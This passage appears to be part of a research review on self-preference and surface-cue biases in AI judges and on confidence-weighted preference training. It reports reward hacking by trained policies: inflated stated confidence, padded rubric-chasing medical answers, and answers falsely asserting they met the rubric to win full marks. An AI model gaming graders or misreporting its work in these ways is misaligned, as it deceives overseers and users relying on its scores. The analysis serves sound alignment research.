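Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with answers and human votes from Chatbot Arena. They first measured self-preference in eight judges by checking how often each agreed with the human votes. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. The difference, 0.52, was the largest bias among the eight judges.

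That gap isn't conclusive, because noisy votes can also produce one. If GPT-4's answer were truly better in 95% of pairs and people voted wrongly in 10%, a perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it.

For the perplexity test, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Most of the six judges with available perplexities chose the lower-perplexity answer more often, and in four of them the tendency was stronger than in people. The relationship was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, except in two weak models. Newer Llama models showed the same pattern. This suggests that the preference comes from familiarity rather than authorship.

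The study calculated each judge's token probabilities and averaged them over both answer orders, but its perplexity results show only how often an answer won, not how confident the judge was. It also has no perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. The study is correlational. People's votes roughly control for quality, but predictable text may also differ in length, fluency or formatting, which judges could favor for reasons unrelated to predictability.

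Chen and colleagues came closer to an experiment by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. This reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two models on the same data, which presumably makes them write more alike, also reduced the bias of both. Familiarity could explain both results, but any other explanation based on style fits them equally well, because nobody measured perplexity before and after.

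Some findings fit the familiarity account badly. Nearly half of the models that Yang and colleagues tested preferred other models' answers to their own, which should be rare if judges generally favor the text to which they assign the highest probability. All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, although some were built on Llama or DeBERTa. These reward models may all favor a certain style that Qwen happens to write in, and a policy could learn that style whether or not it resembles the judge's own.

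## Training weighted by judge confidence

Plain DPO gives a judge's uncertain verdicts the same weight as its confident ones. In the models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, cues mostly flipped uncertain verdicts, so giving those verdicts less weight should limit the harm. But a cue can also make a judge more confident, and giving confident verdicts more weight would then train the policy more strongly toward the cue. Which effect is larger depends on how training uses confidence and on which pairs the judge is confident about.

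### Soft labels

A soft label gives the probability that the preferred answer is better, instead of only naming a winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains that this probability can come from a vote among human raters or from a model's scores. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used an AI judge, which wrote out its thoughts on two summaries and then assigned probabilities to the tokens "1" and "2". Those probabilities became the label. Newer judges that reason first often give the verdict token a probability close to 1, so labels made this way may hardly be soft.

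To see what a soft label does in DPO, let h be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, which is the policy's own margin between the winner w and the loser l. Plain DPO minimizes −log σ(h), which pushes h upward with a strength of 1 − σ(h). With a soft label p, the loss becomes

−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

and the strength of the push becomes p − σ(h). At the start of training, the policy is identical to its frozen copy, so h = 0 and σ(h) = 0.5. A pair with p = 0.6 therefore gets a push of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. The push ends once σ(h) reaches 0.6, when the policy favors the winner as strongly as the judge did.

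Soft labels can also train reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that they reduced the learning of wrong and ambiguous preferences but didn't help the reward model tell similar answers apart. Adding a required margin to the loss helped slightly. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tested such a margin on its own. GPT-4 graded how much better the preferred answer was, on four levels from negligible to distinctly superior, and the reward model minimized

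−log σ(r(w) − r(l) − m)

where r is the reward model's score and m is larger for higher grades. Accuracy on human preferences rose from 60.8% to 61.7%. If GPT-4 gives higher grades to tidier answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers further apart, even if every verdict is right.

Some methods favor confident pairs, but Qin and colleagues also propose a version without GPT-4 that emphasizes the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. It adds a required margin only for pairs whose current margin is below their batch's average.

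### Keeping only the clearest pairs

A simpler approach is to discard the pairs with small margins. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built training pairs from answers at different points in the distribution of reward-model scores. In most cases, the best pairs had a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser two below it. Pairs with winners at the same level but losers one standard deviation above the mean did much worse. The best pairs also beat the common practice of pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, which gives the largest available margin.

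In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose preference pairs by agreement among several reward models. Each pair came with a label for one aspect of quality, and the researchers trained a small reward model for each aspect. They then kept the pairs on which the models for the other aspects agreed most strongly with the label. They expected length to distort this selection because reward models tend to favor longer answers, so they balanced the training data by length and subtracted from each score margin a term proportional to the difference in length between the two answers.

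The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of scored answers. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate estimates what that rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Training pairs | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
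| 30% chosen with a single reward model | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| 30% chosen by agreement, with length correction | 21.0% | 26.1% |

Compared with the random 30%, choosing pairs with a single reward model raised the win rate by 4.9 points and the length-controlled win rate by 3.8. Choosing them by agreement, with the length correction, raised these rates by 6.3 and 6.5 points. This is weak evidence that the single reward model selected pairs that trained the policy to write longer answers, because the two methods differ in more than the length correction, and on a second dataset both raised the length-controlled rate more than the plain one. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they ran their own method without the length correction, which is better evidence that a cue can make this kind of selection worse.

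### Confidence-weighted preference optimization

Instead of discarding uncertain pairs, a developer can multiply each pair's loss by the judge's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, developed this idea for cases where the judge is much smaller than the policy. (A method in *CAT* (2026) is also called confidence-weighted preference optimization, but it uses the policy's confidence in its own answers.)

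The judge in this study, which the paper calls a weak annotator, is a reward model built from OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B. Afzali and colleagues trained it on 30% of a preference dataset, using the existing labels. It then scored both answers in each of the remaining pairs, and the answer with the higher score became the winner. If the margin between the scores is m, the pair's weight is

C = 2σ(m) − 1

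and the policy minimizes −C log σ(h). The weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the margin grows. If σ(m) is the true probability p that the label is right, C equals p − (1 − p), the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. The paper calls C well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but doesn't report how often the annotator is right at each level of confidence.

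At the start of training, the weighted push on a pair is C × 0.5, which equals p − 0.5. This is exactly the push from a soft label:

| Judge's probability for the winner | Plain DPO | Soft label | Weighted by C | Filter that keeps pairs above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The two methods diverge later in training. A soft label stops pushing the policy once the policy's margin matches the judge's, while a weighted pair keeps pushing in the same direction, though more and more weakly.

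### Results against human labels and filtering

Afzali and colleagues tested the method with DPO and two of its variants on three datasets: chatbot conversations, summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback. The main measure is how often another reward model scores the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. GPT-4 also compared the answers. The table averages the published results over the three datasets and three loss functions.

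| Labels for the policy's training | OPT-13B, reward model | OPT-13B, GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-14B, reward model | Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The datasets' own labels | 57.7% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| Earlier method, unweighted | 57.1% | 51.4% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| Annotator's labels, weighted | 61.5% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.7% |

The paper describes the labels in the first row as human, although GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback. In seven of eight comparisons in a separate test with smaller policies, the weighted method also beat DPO trained on all of these labels, even though it used only 30% of them to train the annotator.

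The second row doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the earlier method also uses a different annotator. On the conversations, that annotator agreed with the human labels 52% to 53% of the time, compared with 63% to 64% for the new method's annotator.

A cleaner comparison uses the same annotator and varies only the pairs used to train the policy. Training on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, instead of all pairs, raised the average score from 66.7% to 70.0% for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on a random 30% of pairs would have been a useful control, since a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps.

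Weighting did better than filtering, averaging 72.3% compared with 68.5% for the top 30% and 67.5% for the top 40%. Much of that gap comes from Qwen on helpfulness questions, where weighting led the top 30% by 12 points. Qwen's average fell from 72.7% to 69.4% when the weight was σ(m), which discounts uncertain pairs less strongly, giving a 50/50 verdict half the weight of a certain one.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores for the same setup differ between parts of the paper. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels scores 71.5% on the conversations in one table and 64.4% in another, a larger difference than most of the reported gains. The policies also differ before DPO begins, because each was first fine-tuned on the winning answers. An annotator model chose those answers in the weighted runs and the earlier method's runs, while the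 other runs used the datasets' own labels. The annotator's preference for a cue could therefore enter the policy before any weighting, and the improvements are measured from different baselines. In a direct comparison, which avoids the baseline problem, the weighted Qwen2.5-7B outscored the version trained on human labels on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets tested.

All of these scores come from models that may share the annotator's biases. The scoring model for the Reddit summaries was built on DeBERTa, and Fein and colleagues found that a DeBERTa reward model could pick out correct math answers only when they were much longer than the wrong ones. In *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of biases that survive preference training, the judge's ranking of training methods for an 8-billion-parameter policy also matched their order by answer length. A policy that learned to write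 longer answers could score well on such measures without being better.

Afzali and colleagues don't report the length, formatting or hedging of the trained policies' answers, in the main text or the appendices. In the few examples they print, the weighted policy's answers are sometimes shorter than the starting model's and sometimes longer. When asked how to keep a nature journal, the weighted policy gives 21 words of advice, while the starting model replies with 64 words of questions. For a post about broken trust, the weighted policy's summary has 62 words and the starting model's has 40, though their content is much the same. None of the examples comes from a policy trained without the weighting.

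### When weighting amplifies errors

Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs. It gets 80 right, each with a margin of 0.5, which gives each a weight of 0.245. A cue leads it to get the other 20 wrong, each with a margin of 1.1 and a weight of 0.50. The wrong pairs have a total weight of 10.0 and the right ones 19.6, so weighting raises the errors' share of the training signal from 20% to 34%.

If the cue had changed the judge's choice only in close comparisons, the wrong pairs might each have had a margin of 0.2 and a weight of 0.10. Their total weight would be 2.0, or 9% of the training signal, so weighting would have cut their influence by more than half.

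In general, let e be the share of pairs that the cue causes the judge to get wrong, C₁ their mean weight, and C₀ the mean weight of all other pairs. The errors' share of the total weight is

S = e C₁ / (e C₁ + (1 − e) C₀)

This is greater than e exactly when C₁ > e C₁ + (1 − e) C₀, which simplifies to C₁ > C₀. Weighting therefore amplifies a cue's errors only if the wrong pairs have a higher mean weight than the other pairs. It multiplies the ratio of wrong pairs to other pairs by C₁/C₀, which raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.51 in the first example and lowers it to 0.10 in the second.

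The main argument for weighting is that confident verdicts are usually right more often. If a judge's confidence is calibrated, its errors are concentrated in low-weight pairs, so weighting can't raise their share of the total weight. This holds even without perfect calibration, as long as errors have lower weights on average than correct verdicts. In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV was rarely wrong when its confidence was above 0.99, even on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. Weighting by that confidence should reduce the influence of its errors.

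Other judges are less suited to confidence weighting. The token probabilities of Qi and colleagues' three Qwen judges had AUROCs below 0.5, so weighting by those probabilities would tend to favor errors. In Singhal and colleagues' early reward models, large margins mostly favored longer answers, whether or not those answers were labeled as better.

An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that weighting helps, because AUROC depends only on how the weights rank the verdicts, not on their size. Suppose every right verdict has a weight of 0.2, while three of four wrong ones have 0.1 and the fourth has 0.9. The AUROC is 0.75, but the wrong verdicts have a mean weight of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the right ones, so a few very confident errors can be enough to make weighting amplify the wrong verdicts. One of the annotator's most confident disagreements with a human label had a weight of 0.9999. The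 choice was between two barely relevant replies to someone who wanted to avoid paying taxes.

Afzali and colleagues tested weighting with systematically wrong labels by training the annotator partly on examples that marked harmful answers as preferred. As these examples grew from 5% to 20% of its training data, the weighted policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, while the earlier unweighted method's score fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. Weighting may have limited the damage, though the difference in annotators could also explain the result. The result also may not apply to surface cues.

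Weighting no longer helped when the policy wrote the answers to be judged during training. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, the score on the conversations was 55.1% with weighting and 56.3% without it, compared with 85.3% when a separate reward model supplied the labels. On Reddit summaries, both versions that used the weak annotator ended up below 50%, worse than where they had started. The paper's explanation is that the policy's answers came to differ from those the annotator had trained on. The annotator's confidence evidently didn't fall enough on these unfamiliar answers for weighting to help.

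### How weighting can teach a cue when every label is right

The condition above only concerns wrong labels, but a policy can also learn a cue from pairs that the judge labels correctly. In another invented example, one answer in every pair is better by one unit, and a coin toss decides which answer is longer by one unit. The judge follows the cue model from the first section, with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on length. The better answer always wins, by a margin of 1.5 when it is longer and 0.5 when it is shorter.

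Plain DPO gets no signal in favor of length from these labels, because the winner is longer in exactly half of the pairs. With confidence weighting, a pair has a weight of 0.635 if the winner is longer and 0.245 if it is shorter. Pairs with a longer winner make up 72% of the total weight, so the policy learns to favor longer answers even though no label is wrong. Soft labels give the policy the same push at the start of training. Filtering is worse, because if the developer keeps only the more confident half of the pairs, the winner is longer in every one.

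Weighting amplifies a cue whenever pairs where the response with the cue wins have a higher average weight than pairs where it loses. If a judge's margins follow the cue model, this will usually be true of any cue the judge favors. Weighting could then both reduce the share of wrong labels and increase the cue's influence. An audit that only checks whether the confident labels are correct would not detect the increased influence.

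A developer who can estimate how much weight the judge gives a cue can subtract the cue's contribution from the margin before calculating C. In the example, every margin would then be 1, and all pairs would count equally. Zhang and colleagues' length correction works in roughly this way, but the developer has to know which cue to remove. The correction would also remove some legitimate signal if longer answers are better for reasons the judge has detected.

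### Penalties for uncertain rewards

Confidence can also enter training as a penalty on the reward itself:

adjusted reward = r − λu

where u measures how uncertain the reward is and λ sets the size of the penalty. This discourages the policy from producing answers that may only look good because the judge can't assess them well. One way to estimate u is to score each answer with several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Qin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

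A penalty based on disagreement can't detect a bias that all the models share. If five reward models each give a half-point bonus for headings, the average reward rises by half a point and the disagreement doesn't change. *BA-DPO* found a similar problem with human annotators who all favored longer answers. A training method designed to handle differences between groups of annotators reduced neither the length of the policy's answers nor its preference for longer ones, because the groups didn't disagree about length.

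Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Suppose a dataset compares a bad answer with a good one only once. If the good answer is better by one unit, the bad one has a 27% chance of winning under the usual preference model. If it wins, DPO learns to favor it based on that single comparison. They prove that in some such cases, DPO and several of its variants have at least a 10% chance of ending up substantially worse than the best available policy, even if that policy is close to the starting model.

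Their method discounts answers that the data covers poorly and gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs until those pairs stop affecting training. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test scored by an AI judge. The method protects against chance errors in rare cases, but a cue like length appears throughout the data and may be well covered. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the judge's preference for length more certain without reducing its bias.

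Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, combine a penalty with weighting. A model breaks each answer into a graph of claims and the links that support them. The answer counts as uncertain if repeated attempts produce different graphs or if a verifier is unsure about the claims. The loss for a pair is

−w log σ(h + γΔr)

where Δr is the difference between two rewards that already include the uncertainty penalty, γ controls its influence, and w falls as the average uncertainty of the two answers rises. A lower limit, w_min, ensures that every pair keeps some weight. The paper shows that if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bias that weighting adds is at most about (1 − w_min) × ε. With 20% wrong labels and a lower limit of 0.5, that would be 0.10, up to a constant. A higher limit thus reduces the possible harm when weights are related to errors, but it also makes weighting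 less useful.

### The missing comparison of surface features

No published experiment seems to have compared the length, formatting or hedging of answers after weighted and unweighted training on the same pairs, with everything else equal, though two studies come close.

Abas and colleagues' method raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 58.7% with plain DPO to 62.8%, while the average number of reasoning steps barely changed, from 4.2 to 4.4. Formatting problems and missing final answers rose from 23 to 41 of every 100 errors, which they attribute to the training not rewarding presentation. Because the method adds a new reward as well as weights, the results don't show what weighting alone does. The weights also come from the analysis of the reasoning, not from a judge's margin.

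Singhal and colleagues tested roughly the reverse of confidence filtering. They trained new reward models only on the pairs where the original reward model had low confidence, about half of the data, and then used the new reward models to train policies with PPO.

| Dataset | Answer length, all pairs | Answer length, low-confidence pairs | Win rate against the policy trained with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
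| WebGPT | 230 tokens | 141 tokens | 44% |
| Stack | 257 tokens | 244 tokens | 44% |
| RLCD | 94 tokens | 97 tokens | 50% |

The starting model averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, so removing the confident pairs eliminated more than two-thirds of the growth in length. This would be expected if the confident pairs taught the reward model to favor length. Removing them had little effect on the other two datasets. The new reward models were also 3 to 11 points less accurate, so part of the change on WebGPT may come from a weaker training signal. The 44% is hard to interpret because the judges that compared the policies may favor longer answers.

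A decisive experiment would use the same pairs, labels, judge, and starting model to train three policies: one with equal weights, one weighted by the judge's confidence, and one with the same confidence values shuffled randomly among the pairs. The weights should average 1 in each case. The shuffled weights serve as a control because uneven weights effectively reduce the amount of data, which could change the policy's answers for reasons unrelated to the judge's confidence. A fourth policy could use confidence values with the estimated effect of length or formatting subtracted.

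The researchers would then measure length, formatting and hedging on new prompts, and correctness on questions with known answers. Comparing the weighted policy only with its starting model wouldn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because plain DPO also changes length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that policies trained with plain DPO write longer answers than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data, and that the effect grows as β gets smaller. The researchers should therefore compare the policies at the same β and at a similar distance from the starting model, over several training runs. If the policy trained with real confidence used a cue more than one trained with shuffled confidence, and subtracting the cue's effect from the confidence removed the difference, the policy would have learned the cue from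 the judge's confidence.

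## Training runs: which features policies pick up

The policies in Singhal and colleagues' early experiments learned to write longer answers. In later training runs, policies also learned to state higher confidence, cover more topics and claim that their answers were correct. The studies report the judges' verdicts or scores but don't analyze how confident the judges were.

To show that the judge caused such changes, researchers need two runs with the same starting model, prompts and training method but different judges. Only two of the studies below include such a pair, one on stated confidence and one on rubrics.

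### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced overconfident answers to the reward model. They first took pairs of answers from RewardBench, told the reward model in a prompt that each answer would end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and added a random score to each answer. In one version, the two answers were identical except that one ended with a high score (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the answer with the high score, even when the dataset labeled that answer as the worse of its original pair. In another version, the better answer got the low score and the worse answer got the high one, which made the reward models choose the worse answer much more often. Every reward model they tested had this bias to some degree, though it was weaker when the prompt didn't explain the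 scale.

When prompted to state its confidence, a policy can raise its reward by stating 10 instead of 6, without improving the answer. To see whether policies learn to do this, the researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts and added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn ones. They compared the results with ordinary PPO on the same prompts without these requests, and with two remedies.

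One remedy is to retrain the reward model. It sees a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, each with a high number H and a low number L, and minimizes

−log σ(R(c, H) − R(c, L)) − log σ(R(r, L) − R(r, H))

where R is the reward model's score. This teaches it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

The other remedy keeps the reward model and changes how PPO uses its score. The reward model scores the answer without the confidence statement, which gives r, and the policy receives

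r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, the policy gains an extra point for stating full confidence and loses a point for stating none. For an answer one point below average, it's the other way around. The stated confidence therefore works like a bet on the answer. But the payoff is linear in s, so the policy does best by stating 10 if it expects to beat the average and 0 if it doesn't. An honest 7 is never the best choice.

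The table averages the published results for Llama3-8B over six sets of questions, which the policy answered without reasoning first. ECE is in percentage points. The average stated confidence is again at most the sum of ECE and accuracy.

| Training | ECE | Accuracy | Sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.6 | 51.5% | 94 | 0.55 |
| PPO without confidence requests | 41.1 | 54.1% | 95 | 0.55 |
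| PPO with confidence requests | 45.9 | 53.8% | 100 | 0.51 |
| Same, with retrained reward model | 37.5 | 54.4% | 92 | 0.56 |
| Same, with adjusted reward | 33.4 | 53.6% | 87 | 0.54 |

The policy in the third row seems to have learned to state a confidence of 10 almost every time. On grade-school math and on an object-counting task, its ECE and accuracy add up to exactly 100 and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, as they would if it always stated 10.

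Ordinary PPO had much less effect. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B the expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six datasets, because accuracy rose more than stated confidence. This policy never had to state its confidence during training, so it had little opportunity to learn that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that state high confidence.

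The third and fourth rows are the controlled comparison, because these runs differed only in the reward model. Retraining it lowered the average ECE from 45.9 to 37.5 points for Llama3-8B and from about 41 to 33 for Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that the reward model caused some of the overconfidence, at least in the confidence scores that the policies gave when prompted. The experiment didn't measure whether the policies also hedged less in ordinary prose.

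Both remedies mainly lowered the policy's stated confidence. The AUROC stayed near 0.55, so stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, the retrained reward model now preferred low confidence on rejected answers, but its preference for high confidence on chosen answers had also weakened. When the researchers combined the retraining with the usual preference loss, the policy's average ECE was 45.3 points, almost as high as with the original reward model.

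Adding the confidence comparisons to DPO made Mistral-7B better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, it raised the model's average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowered its ECE from 32 to 26 points.

### Coverage and length under a rubric

A rubric breaks quality down into criteria, such as whether a medical answer lists at least three symptoms. A judge, called a verifier, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GRPO. In each domain, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models not used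 in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then assessed the answers.

A policy can raise this kind of reward in two ways without improving. The verifier might credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it might apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important. Comparing the verifier's judgments with the panel's on the same rubric reveals the verifier's errors. The researchers looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel judge answers with and without it.

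**Verifier errors.** On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier credited but hadn't credited at the previous check, and measured what share of them all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier and domain | New credits that the panel rejected | Growth in answer length |
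|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

Answers grew more with the weaker verifier in both domains, and the setups differed only in the verifier. This is fairly direct evidence that a less accurate judge can lead a policy to write longer answers, although each setup was run only once, so chance could account for part of the gap. Answers also grew with the stronger verifier.

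The rising share of rejected credits is harder to interpret, because it can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the verifier any more than before. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few new credits on merit, so wrong credits that come and go between checks make up more of the total.

The panel's scores don't have this problem, and they also suggest exploitation. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written criteria, the same policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 0.316 by then. Larger policies were no less prone to exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of rejected new credits also rose by about 25 points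 for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had language models classify the errors. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the verifier inferred something the answer never said, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related concept or an answer that was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. These errors could encourage longer answers, because each additional topic an answer touches on is another chance to earn credit.

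**Gaps in the rubric.** Even with the stronger verifier, the rubric could reward worse answers. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
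|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried 9%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for what to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for what to avoid. The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

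The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). So the rubric seems to have led the policy to make more claims, some of them wrong, rather than to get a larger share of them wrong.

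The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because no run used a rubric with more weight on avoiding errors. The ratings without the rubric also depend on the panel's prompt, which told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the trained policy's style. No human readers compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points.

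With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31, so the weaker verifier seems to account for more than half of the decline in both domains. The rubric, the stronger verifier's remaining errors, or both may explain the rest.

### Long replies in simulated conversation

Rewarding an answer for what it includes can have a similar effect in everyday conversation. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next. Another copy of the model judged each reply against the one the person actually gave, awarding up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

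The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2 during training, or 1.8 if the policy could reason before replying. But the replies became much less natural. In a blind test, two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. The original model won 36.5% of comparisons, and the two policies trained on the judge's scores won none.

The policies had learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier lines word for word, ask unnecessary questions and reaffirm what the other speaker had said. Some replies offered several alternatives in parentheses. The paper attributes the long monologues to the judge's apparent preference for length, but the scoring criteria alone may explain them. A longer reply is more likely to include what the person actually said, and neither criterion penalizes the extra text. Offering several alternatives would work for the same reason.

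Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward based on length, but the policy then found others. They don't describe these in detail or report how often each occurred.

Before training, the team checked that the judge's scores correlated at more than 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, and that Claude's scores correlated at more than 0.5 with human ratings on 50 examples. These checks didn't predict how the judge would score replies optimized to get high scores. The exploits were less effective against Claude, but the team didn't train with Claude as the judge because of cost and rate limits. It's therefore unclear how much of the problem came from the small judge and how much from the criteria.

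Training the same model directly on the real replies worked much better. Ordinary fine-tuning reached a win rate of 47%, and a version that also rewarded reasoning that made the real reply more probable reached 50%. So the small model could write natural replies. But these runs replaced the entire reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a preference for length.

The paper also reports that the judge-trained policies gave the real replies lower probabilities than the original model did. The average log-probability was −3.56 for the original model, −4.4 after training without reasoning and −10.2 after training with it. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the blind test. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on a few kinds of reply, which can make a given human reply less probable even if the policy's own replies are good.

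### Claims of correctness

A policy can claim to have met a criterion without meeting it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, which compares two ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. In both, a student model learned from a larger teacher, and only the teacher could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Both students then trained with GRPO on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

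After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that asserted correctness or compliance with the rubric. They flagged 75.2% of answers from the policy that started with fine-tuning and 1.7% of answers from the policy that started with distillation. In one example, the task was to derive a probability distribution from physics. The fine-tuned policy wrote that its answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and the judge gave it full marks. The distilled policy wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

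The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. The new prompt told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quoted text was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
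| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The flagged answers from the fine-tuned policy lost an average of 0.57 points each. Most of this drop came from the new prompt, which alone lowered the policy's average score to 0.422. The judge was still the same model, so it evidently could detect much of the missing content when instructed to look for it. Under the original prompt, it had only to list true or false verdicts, without explanations.

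The distilled policy's score could hardly have changed, because the researchers regraded only the 2% of its answers that were flagged. The regrading therefore doesn't show how its answers would score under the stricter prompt. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini applied strict grading to every answer on a fixed set of science questions. At 3 billion parameters, the policy that started with fine-tuning scored 0.682, compared with 0.735 for the one that started with distillation. At 7 billion, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. These gaps are much smaller, so the damage from unsupported claims probably depends a lot on the judge and the stage of training tested.

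Both policies trained with the same judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of the preparation. The distilled policy rarely made such claims, which shows that a judge's weakness isn't enough by itself for a policy to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned policy may have picked up the habit from the teacher, which was instructed to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Reinforcement learning then made the claims much more common. By step 600, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. GRPO learns from differences between scores, so it could learn nothing from the rubric on those prompts.

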